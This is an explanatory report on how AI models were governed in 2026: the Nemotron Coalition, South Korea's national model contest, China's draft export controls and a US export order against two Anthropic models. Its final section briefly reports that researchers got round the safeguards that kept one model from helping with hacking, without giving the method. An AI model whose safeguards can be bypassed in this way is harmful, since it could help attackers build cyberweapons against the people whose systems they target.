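| Thinking Machines Lab | American AI lab led by Mira Murati | Collaboration on data |

The members have unequal roles. Nvidia and Mistral develop the base model, so they presumably choose its design and the pretraining data. The others contribute data, tests and expertise for post-training and later development. Cursor, for example, can show where a model fails at real programming tasks, but by then Nvidia and Mistral have made the most expensive decisions.

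The Nemotron Coalition avoids most of Tapestry's technical difficulties by training on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's own service. Engineers do not have to merge work from mismatched sites or wait for a slow connection. The arrangement also avoids long negotiations about how much influence each member should have. But members give up control over the machines and must hand over any data they contribute to training.

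The Nemotron Coalition's members otherwise remain independent, and Nvidia expects them to keep developing their own models and products, several of which compete with one another. A strong free base model could save Sarvam or LangChain a great deal of money. India has a stake in both consortia, through Sarvam in the Nemotron Coalition and BharatGen in Tapestry. The two groups also overlap slightly, as someone from Nvidia attended the Tapestry workshop in Paris.

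### Who controls the Nemotron model

Nvidia promised to share the coalition's model openly, but its announcement didn't specify a licence or who would own the model. The model will carry Nvidia's brand, be trained on Nvidia's computers and feed into Nvidia's product line, so Nvidia will most likely publish it. Mistral may have negotiated its own rights as co-developer.

In the announcement, Nvidia also reserves "sole discretion" over the release and timing of the products it describes. Companies often include such wording in press releases to protect themselves from lawsuits, so it is weak evidence of what Nvidia intends. But it does mean that the members cannot enforce the public promise. If Nvidia delayed the model or kept it private, they would have to rely on the terms of their private agreements.

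This is less worrying because Nvidia has kept publishing capable models. It released Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion weights, on 11 March 2026 under its own open model licence (Nvidia, 2026). Nemotron 3 Ultra followed on 4 June under OpenMDW 1.1, a licence written for AI models. Ultra has 550 billion weights, of which 55 billion are active at a time, and is slightly larger than the model that EUROPA plans to release in 2027.

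Neither of these is the coalition's model. Nvidia (2026) names itself as Ultra's only developer and says the work ran from December 2025 to April 2026, so it began more than three months before the coalition existed. It is unclear whether the coalition had released a model of its own by December 2026.

According to Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), the company publishes datasets, training recipes and evaluation methods along with the weights of its existing Nemotron models, which is more than most developers of open-weight models release. If the coalition releases its model in the same way, anyone will be able to study and adapt it, and Nvidia will not be able to recall it. Until the release, Nvidia can stop the project at any time by withdrawing its machines.

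Nvidia has a commercial reason to release open models. It sells chips to many of the organisations that would run them, so it can profit from a model that it gives away. The newsletter Turing Post describes the coalition as an attempt to draw open AI development onto Nvidia's computers and software. Nvidia also publishes a version of Ultra in NVFP4, a compact number format designed for its own chips, which lets users run the model with less hardware. Users can convert the published weights to other formats, but Nemotron models will probably remain easiest to run on Nvidia's chips.

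## South Korea's national foundation model competition

South Korea's Independent AI Foundation Model project, Dokpamo for short, is a state-funded contest to build sovereign AI models. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched it in June 2025, chose five company-led teams that August and has since eliminated teams in stages. Three remained in December 2026, and the ministry plans to cut the number to two in February 2027.

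Tapestry and the Nemotron Coalition ask organisations to pool their work in one base model. In South Korea's competition, company-led consortia build separate models and compete for chips and data. They need the ministry's approval but not one another's agreement.

### Five teams and their public support

The competition began with 15 consortia, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). The ministry chose five, led by LG AI Research, the telephone company SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, the internet company Naver's cloud business, and NC AI, which grew out of a video-game company. According to The Asia Business Daily, the ministry gave high marks to applicants whose open-source policies would let other companies use their models commercially. The unsuccessful applicants included Kakao, KT and the start-up Motif Technologies.

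Upstage, NC AI and LG were each to receive either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of its older H100s. SK Telecom and Naver leased chips to the government for the project, so they got none in the first year. The government also set aside 10 billion won for data that the teams would share, 20 billion won for broadcast video, and 2.8 billion won for each team to build its own datasets. It offered to pay for researchers from abroad, but only Upstage asked for this support.

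Estimates of the total budget range from about 200 billion won ($136 million) in The Korea Times' *Consortia unveil models for national AI project* to about $350 million in Kan and colleagues. For the third round, the ministry raised each team's allowance from 768 B200 GPUs to about 1,000. Over six months, that is roughly 4.4 million chip-hours per team, a little under half of OpenEuroLLM's award. Each B200 does several times as much work per hour as the A100s that trained Prelude.

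### How the ministry scores the models

Each round has been scored out of 100 points, with 40 for benchmarks, 35 for expert review and 25 for user tests. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) gives the ministry's breakdown for August 2026, when four teams took part.

| Part of the score | Points | Who judged | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 25 | An independent testing company | 9.48 | 11.9 (Motif) |
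| Korean language, safety, mathematics and other tests | 15 | The state's National Information Society Agency | 13.05 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Expert review | 35 | Ten outside specialists | 28.75 | 29.5 (LG) |
| Professional users | 15 | 49 heads of AI start-ups | 10.53 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) |
| General public | 10 | 185 people, chosen by age and sex quotas | 7.03 | 7.6 (LG) |

The ministry sets these rules after consulting the competing companies. In the first round, for example, the teams agreed to include some benchmarks tailored to each team's goals. Eliminated teams have no part in the talks about the next round, which matters because the survivors have their own interests. 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*, reports that some of the survivors said benchmarks should count for less in round three. All three survivors had scored well below Motif on the largest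 benchmark.

The ministry's scoring influences technical decisions that participants in BigScience and OpenEuroLLM negotiated among themselves. The experts praised Upstage for working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, and SK Telecom for already running its model in large commercial services. A team that wants to stay in the contest therefore has reason to spend engineers' time on Korean chips and finished products, even if its researchers would rather improve the model's reasoning. It can ignore the ministry's preferences, but it could lose its chips six months later.

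Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University warns that if a foreign index counts for too much, the national budget ends up "optimised" for a foreign leaderboard (서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). Lee would either set a pass mark on such an index or give it 20 to 30 per cent of the score. It already counted for 25 per cent in August, so the harder problem is probably measuring usability, which Lee says the ministry should do with repeatable figures such as response time and running cost.

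### Why the ministry removed Naver Cloud

The five teams presented their first models on 30 December 2025. Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X OMNI worked with text, images and audio. It used encoders, separate networks that turn images and audio into numbers the language model can process. Naver had taken these encoders, with their trained weights, from Alibaba's open Qwen models.

On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI, although it had planned to remove only one team. NC AI had the lowest score. Naver Cloud's score would have qualified it for the next round, but the ministry ruled that its model was not original enough.

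The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* sets out the ministry's test. To meet the technical requirement, a team had to train its model "end-to-end from scratch", with its own architecture, data and training process, though it could use open-source tools. It also had to be free of outside licensing limits, disclose what it had borrowed and follow the open-source licences. Naver's encoders raised no licensing problem, but Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the company was wrong to use the weights unchanged. He said a team that started from an open model had to wipe the weights completely and retrain them on data it had secured itself.

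Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed parts played a minor role. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the ministry did not consider this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun. Naver then accepted the decision and declined to compete for the vacant place, although the ministry would have allowed it to.

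It is less clear whether Naver should have known the rule. Ryu said that the project guidelines contained examples, that information sessions had explained the idea, and that as far as Ryu knew the company had never asked about the encoders. Kan and colleagues say the government had been vague about what teams could borrow, and decided only after teams had submitted their models that foreign designs were acceptable but foreign weights were not, even in auxiliary parts. Ryu later promised to consult researchers and companies and write more detailed guidance on "from scratch", which suggests that this criticism has some merit.

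The rule offers little protection against a sudden cut-off, since Naver already had the encoders, but it does protect the ability to build the next version. If Alibaba stopped publishing its weights, a team that had trained its own encoder would already know how to improve it, unlike a team that had only borrowed one. A team that trains every part can also find out what data went into each part.

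The contest lost a company that had been training language models since before ChatGPT, over components it said it could replace. The remaining teams also have to use scarce chips on parts that others release for free. Applied elsewhere, the rule as Ryu explained it would probably admit Europe's Prelude, which follows Qwen's design but has its own weights. It would exclude Singapore's current SEA-LION models and every other derivative model. Ryu mentioned graded scores as one option for later rounds, which would let the ministry penalise a borrowed encoder less than a borrowed language model.

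### The August 2026 result

Motif won the vacant place. It had fewer than 30 staff and had raised $17 million. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for its new model, including experiments, cost about $15 million. The ministry eliminated Motif from the competition on 18 August 2026.

| Team | Model | Intelligence Index, out of 100 | User tests, out of 25 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
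| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | 14.1 | Out |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | 18.1 | Through |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 19.1 | Through |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 18.9 | Through |

The ministry appears to have divided each index score by four to give a mark out of 25, so Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage was worth only about 2.5 points in the contest. Upstage more than made up for this with a four-point lead in the user tests. Kan and colleagues, who call Motif 3 the best open model from outside China, argue that a ten-point gap on the index has almost always meant a large jump in ability.

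There are reasons to be wary of the index too. In July, AfterQuery, an American data company, reportedly offered to raise the teams' scores on particular benchmarks. Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no sign of systematic memorisation or of training to the test. People in the industry objected that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, so it cannot check how a team trained the model.

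The user tests look weaker still. The testers knew which company had made each model, and some of the teams think this favours well-known companies. According to 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*, nobody has established how much difference it made. The testers also used websites built around the models, so a small company could lose points for a clumsy interface, regardless of how good its model was. Motif filed an objection but did not regain its place. It had at first accepted the result and objected nine days later, according to 유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*.

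### What the teams published and who runs the services

All four teams published their newest models in July 2026, before the ministry announced the result, so anyone can still build on the losing team's model. In the first round, SK Telecom's A.X K1 had about 500 billion weights and LG's K-EXAONE had 236 billion. Kan and colleagues report that in the second round the two start-ups' models, Motif 3 and Solar Open 2, were less than half the size of A.X K2 and K-EXAONE 2.0.

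The contest reportedly requires teams to open-source all their technical components, though teams can still choose the licence. A.X K1's licence is permissive, but a business would have to check the terms of each of the other models before relying on it.

The ministry has more control over the services that most Koreans will use than over the published weights. On 28 August it chose consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao to run "AI for all", a set of free chatbots and agents based on Korean models. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that these services will also connect with government systems. The proposed 2027 budget includes 250 billion won for the scheme, part of which would rent about 2,000 B200 GPUs. Officials expect these to support 10 million users a day (서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈'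 1만장 확보에 3.85조*).

Each operator runs its own service and could presumably block a user or withdraw a feature. The ministry can end the subsidy, and the government can close the connection to its systems. Companies that do well in the model contest do not automatically become operators. KT and Kakao failed to win places in the contest in August 2025, while LG and Upstage, which are still competing, lead none of the three services.

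### The gap to the frontier and the new programme

The project originally aimed for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. At the August briefing, the ministry showed that Anthropic's Claude Opus had scored 63 on the same index. Motif 3 had reached about 75 per cent of that score, and the three surviving models between 49 and 59 per cent. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) quotes Ryu on a "growing consensus" for moving away from the contest and towards models comparable to the frontier. The ministry was considering whether to give its chips to a single developer instead of dividing them.

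For several weeks it was unclear whether the contest would continue. By late September the ministry was reportedly reviewing whether to hold the third evaluation and whether to set up a special company to build a frontier model. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon then wrote on Facebook that the project would go ahead, since many industries need cheaper, specialised models more than the largest ones. The government had attributed the review to rapid American and Chinese progress. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reports that Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that this had been just as true in 2025 and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

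In October the ministry announced that it would keep the contest, steer its models towards industrial use, and start a separate frontier programme.

| | Existing contest | Frontier programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 1,000 B200s per team | 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips |
| Public money | About 200 billion won at launch | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) proposed |
| Form of support | Chips, data and grants | Equity investment, with private money alongside |
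| Target | 95 per cent of leading models | Close to the best Chinese open models |
| Next decision | Two finalists, mid-February 2027 | Recipient, around February 2027 |

Ryu said in an interview that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*). The ministry first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two finalists. Bae told parliament on 23 October that it changed its mind because giving a chosen few ten times as many chips would have looked like favouritism (서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*). The ministry will instead hold an open competition that start-ups and companies outside the contest can also enter, so Naver or Motif could return.

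Equity could give the state more lasting influence than the contest does. A ministry that lends chips can take them back at the next evaluation, but a shareholder may be able to vote on what the company does with the finished model. Ryu also described the planned model as a national security and strategic asset. If the government sees the model that way, it has less reason to publish the weights, even though it rewarded openness when it chose the first five teams.

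Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the country needs both tracks, because companies and public bodies would probably prefer a successful frontier model to the contest's winners. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the ministry to define its goal first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different", as quoted by Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. Bae's argument for smaller specialised models partly answers Lee Seong-yeob's objection, but a ministry that wanted only specialised models would not need a national contest to find the best general model.

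Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. The frontier money was to come from a new Future Fund, and the parties cut spending linked to that fund from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won, according to *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026). Those totals do not show whether the 4.7 trillion won was cut. The ministry had planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed.

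LG, SK Telecom and Upstage have until the end of January to improve their models. In November the ministry and the three companies were discussing whether to hide the developers' names from the next group of testers, as Motif had asked. The ministry has also considered giving the two finalists some advantage in the frontier competition, but Ryu does not want this to distort the choice of who gets the money.

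## China's open-weight companies and the state's export controls

China's leading models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, rather than from an open consortium or a closed national programme. Each company trains its own models and decides whether to publish the weights. Unlike OpenEuroLLM, the companies do not need partners to agree on the design, and unlike in South Korea, no ministry scores the results. But the Chinese state influences which chips they can get, which services they may offer the public in China and what technology they may send abroad.

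### What the state controls

Chinese developers once depended on foreign model weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes two shocks in late 2022: the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips in October, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT a month later. Many Chinese labs responded by building on Meta's Llama.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the chip restrictions with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds. Beijing has also urged companies to buy Chinese chips, which narrows their choice further.

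The state most tightly controls AI services offered to the public. Since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion in China has had to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the internet regulator. Carnegie Endowment (2023) counts the draft of these rules among China's three most concrete and influential AI regulations. Controlling information is one of their central aims, so companies have to train their models to handle political subjects cautiously. The rules do not cover research or services that are unavailable to the public in China. A general AI law is on the legislature's work plan, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that there is no official draft.

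The state can also block the sale of a company that has moved abroad. Manus, which makes an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks), moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August (荣, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*).

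### The 2026 models

| Model | Developer | Weights | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | The weights |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | More than 2 trillion | The weights of an open version |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | The complete weights, under the MIT licence |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | More than 2 trillion | A hosted service |

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell a model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Other Chinese models have slightly stricter licences. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. None of these licences has restrictions like the thirteen in BLOOM's.

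Chinese companies usually keep their training data private, though they often publish detailed reports on a model's design. Such models do not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard for open source, even when released under the MIT licence.

Size also limits what people can do with open-weight models. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 5,600 gigabytes, forty times as much as the larger Apertus model. Compressing each weight to half a byte still leaves 1,400 gigabytes, which requires a cluster of expensive chips. Most people who are free to download K3 will therefore use a copy hosted by a company. That company can cut them off, but they can move to another host, which Baidu's customers cannot do.

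### How Singapore builds on Qwen

In November 2025, AI Singapore, the government-funded programme behind the SEA-LION models, released a version of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with about 33 billion weights and an Apache 2.0 licence.

The further training used more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. Alibaba had trained the original model on about 36 trillion tokens, so Singapore's share was around 0.3 per cent. That can be enough to improve a model's Malay or Thai considerably, because the added text is concentrated in a few languages. But nearly all the other information in the model comes from material that Alibaba chose and has not published.

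Neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can switch off AI Singapore's copy of Alibaba's model, and AI Singapore can retrain the copy to change behaviour it dislikes. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1 to answer questions on subjects that China censors, and published the retrained version.

Singapore has no control over the choices Alibaba made during pretraining. It can't change the mixture of languages in the original 36 trillion tokens, and if the model shows an odd bias, Singapore's engineers can test for it and train against it but can't trace it to a source. Singapore also has no say in whether Alibaba releases another open Qwen model, how large it is or which languages it favours. South Korea's ministry removed Naver from its competition for depending on Qwen, even though Naver's dependence was much smaller than Singapore's.

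AI Singapore can protect itself by switching to another base model. It can reuse its regional text, examples of good answers and tests, as it did with Apertus in 2026, but each switch requires another round of training. The risk is greater if several companies close their models at about the same time, because the fully open alternatives are weaker.

### The draft controls of 16 October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The ministries invited comments until 15 November.

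A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three tests, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) takes from the draft's annex:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act, and the second will often catch a model that the first misses. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion weights, uses a twentieth of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. The formula used earlier for Prelude gives

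$$6 \times (1.4 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, only a quarter of the limit, but the model is well over the limit for size.

The ranking test can also cover smaller models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has fewer than 2 trillion weights, but 荣 places it in the global top ten. This test is also the hardest to plan for, because a model's status depends on its rivals. A model that needs a licence when it is finished could no longer need one three months later, after a few American releases.

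The draft would require a licence for models trained on "important data", whatever their size, and would ban exports of models trained on "core data" and then offered as a service. Both terms come from China's data security law, which uses "core data" only for data that bear on national security and the foundations of the economy. The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and of high-performing agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

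Other advanced agents would need a licence, as would designs for AI chips at 14 nanometres or below and the technology for clusters of more than 10,000 chips. The tests for advanced agents include whether a system can coordinate at least 60 agents at once and whether it can use at least 200 outside tools.

The commerce ministry told reporters in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the draft list would leave out technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases would get an automatic licence, which the ministry says should in effect let a company export as soon as it files. Chinese companies could also get one for computing centres they build and run abroad. Selling access to a model through an API, an app or a website would not count as exporting it.

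| Case | Likely treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A ministry abroad runs a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that it has already downloaded | Outside the controls |
| A Chinese company publishes a new model that meets none of the tests | No licence needed |
| A Chinese company publishes a new model with 2.5 trillion weights | Automatic licence |
| A foreign developer uses ERNIE 5.0 through an API | Outside the controls |
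| A foreign bank wants to install ERNIE 5.0 on its own servers | Ordinary licence |
| A Chinese company wants to publish a model trained on core data and offered as a service | Banned |

### What a company must do before it publishes

A company must first decide for itself whether its model is on the list. It can easily count the weights and estimate the operations, but checking trillions of tokens for important or core data is harder. A mistake could mean that an export the company thought was unrestricted is actually banned. Outsiders could not do this check because they do not have the data.

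If the model needs a licence, the company must apply before publishing it. The automatic licence should make this quick, but the ministry will know about each major release in advance and can ask questions. Once the weights are public, later downloads presumably need no further permission. That exemption covers only what the company has released, so its unpublished data methods and training techniques could still need a licence, for example if its engineers taught them to a foreign partner.

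Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they export any technology on the draft list, including exports they had begun but not completed. This duty lasts until the final list takes effect. It covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and sales that put the technology's owner under foreign control. Registration gives the ministry information but does not license the export.

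Companies seem to treat publishing weights as requiring registration. On 23 October the Shanghai developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models for open-source release and overseas licensing, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), so a company can evidently register a model before releasing it. A day earlier, 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported that both MiniMax and DeepSeek had completed the process. The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker, because neither company immediately answered Reuters's request for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

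### What changes for foreign users

The draft changes almost nothing about the Qwen model that AI Singapore already has. The rules apply to exports from China, and AI Singapore exports nothing from China when it retrains a published model. The same is true of a hospital in Brazil or a start-up in Kenya.

Their next upgrade is less certain. A new Qwen model with 33 billion weights would probably fall outside the controls unless it ranked in the top ten or contained important data. A successor to Kimi K3 would almost certainly need a licence. Help from the developer could also become slower. If Alibaba gave AI Singapore unpublished weights or training methods on the list, it would have to register the transfer now and perhaps obtain a licence later. However, the ministry promises automatic approval in some cases, including joint research that uses foreign resources.

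Users in the United States may have more to fear from their own government's restrictions than from China's export controls. Trivium China, a research firm, observed in July 2026 that Washington was moving to restrict Chinese open models from entering the country just as Beijing was considering limits on their export.

### Whether Chinese companies will keep publishing

Chinese leaders present open models as a lasting policy. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026, Xi Jinping again emphasised open source and described AI as a public good. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that the conference launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding signatories and aims mainly to help poorer countries build AI capacity. The commerce ministry has promised easier technology exports among the organization's members. Releasing free weights is an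 easy way to keep that promise, and countries that build on them have a reason to stay on good terms with China.

The draft fits this policy. Its special treatment for open-source releases would make little sense if the ministry wanted to end them, and at least one company completed its registration within a week. 玉渊谭天 also argues that publishing weights helps safety, because testing a leading model takes far fewer chips than training one, so many more researchers and governments can look for dangers. The account is so close to the state that its posts are good evidence of what officials want people to believe, though they do not bind those officials.

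Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish their models' weights. They are short of chips, and foreign customers who run the weights themselves do not use the companies' chips. Publishing also helped them win users abroad who had barely heard of them. Both reasons could weaken as the companies get more chips and become better known. DeepSeek has reportedly just raised $15 billion, and its new investors may prefer customers who pay for access.

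No Chinese rule requires companies to publish their models' weights. Baidu keeps ERNIE 5.0 closed, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, before releasing an open version of Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba could change its mind again, and Singapore would have no grounds for complaint. The draft gives closed services a small advantage, since a company needs a licence to publish its best model's weights but not to sell API access to that model abroad.

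The state has considered going further. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that officials began closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in June 2026, and that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October draft is much closer to light registration. Heads of Chinese labs told Asia Society that they felt no government pressure to close their models, although the press was already reporting that Beijing was considering restrictions. Asia Society concludes that the consensus for open weights may be less durable than the labs believe.

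On this evidence, open releases will probably continue for the next few generations of models, because the companies and the state both benefit from them. Neither has promised to continue if they stop benefiting, and either could stop a release without the other's agreement.

The ban on exporting malicious-code technology could become the most important limit. Beijing worries about the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and Chinese companies are trying to build their own versions. The ministry may have meant the ban for specialised attack tools, but it might also cover a general model that writes and alters malicious code well enough. The automatic licence for open-source releases would not apply to such a model, because banned exports cannot be licensed. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天 that the main concern now is whether the ministries will issue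 clearer guidance.

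## The United States export order on Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, four months before China published its draft, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down worldwide. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

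The government needed only a letter to take control of who could use Fable and Mythos, even though they are one company's products and not part of a government effort such as the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission.

### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to selected companies and agencies through Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and members were supposed to repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Glasswing grew to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.

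On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show powerful new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The firm adds that Anthropic gave the government a preview of its next model, so the company had cooperated before the dispute began.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against use in hacking and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

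Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required an "individually-validated license" before Anthropic exported or transferred the models to any country or any foreign person (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). It also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that night but kept its older models running.

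After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable stayed in place. The Commerce Department removed them four days later, and the public could use Fable again on 1 July.

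The government still had influence over Mythos after the order was lifted. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had restored Mythos only for a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. BIS usually controls a technology by adding it to a published list, which can involve a long public consultation. It can instead send one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to have a licence for a particular export. BIS had previously sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China.

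The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve these letters. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

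Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might be diverted to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm sees some factual basis for the second ground in what the models can reportedly do, but it sees no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner in every country.

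The order's biggest legal weakness is that using a model over the internet may not count as an export. Anthropic's weights stay on its servers, and a user receives only an answer. BIS said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

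Commerce could reply that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build cyberweapons, as Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

The other reply is that foreign labs can train their own models on large numbers of Anthropic's answers, a practice called distillation, so access gradually gives them the technology. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing too, because the deemed-export rule does not cover a program's machine-readable form, even though engineers can, with effort, work out much of the source code from it.

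### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the regulations count a German engineer in California as a foreign person but not an American in Berlin. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign either, so even a passport would not always show whether someone was a foreign person. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people and had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. HSF Kramer says the government gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

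The rule also applied to Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign researchers from the models could exclude some of the people best able to fix the fault that worried the government.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so it can collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it collects this data widely, it could obey a similar order in future by blocking only foreigners. American customers would then have less reason to object, and a government might find such an order easier to impose.

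### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order came after researchers at Amazon reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the workaround allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Kessler later said the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

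Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. It later tested other models on the same tasks and found that weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, matched what Fable had done. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but if the results are right, keeping Fable from foreigners denied Chinese intelligence very little.

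That reply is weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable is the same model behind a set of filters, and Anthropic accepts that no filter is perfect. The government could reasonably fear that someone would find a more serious bypass. Anthropic answers that every company's safeguards have some weakness, so the same standard applied across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the frontier.

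Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' comparable models. But the government soon asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

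Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find too dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. The June order came with no published standard, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

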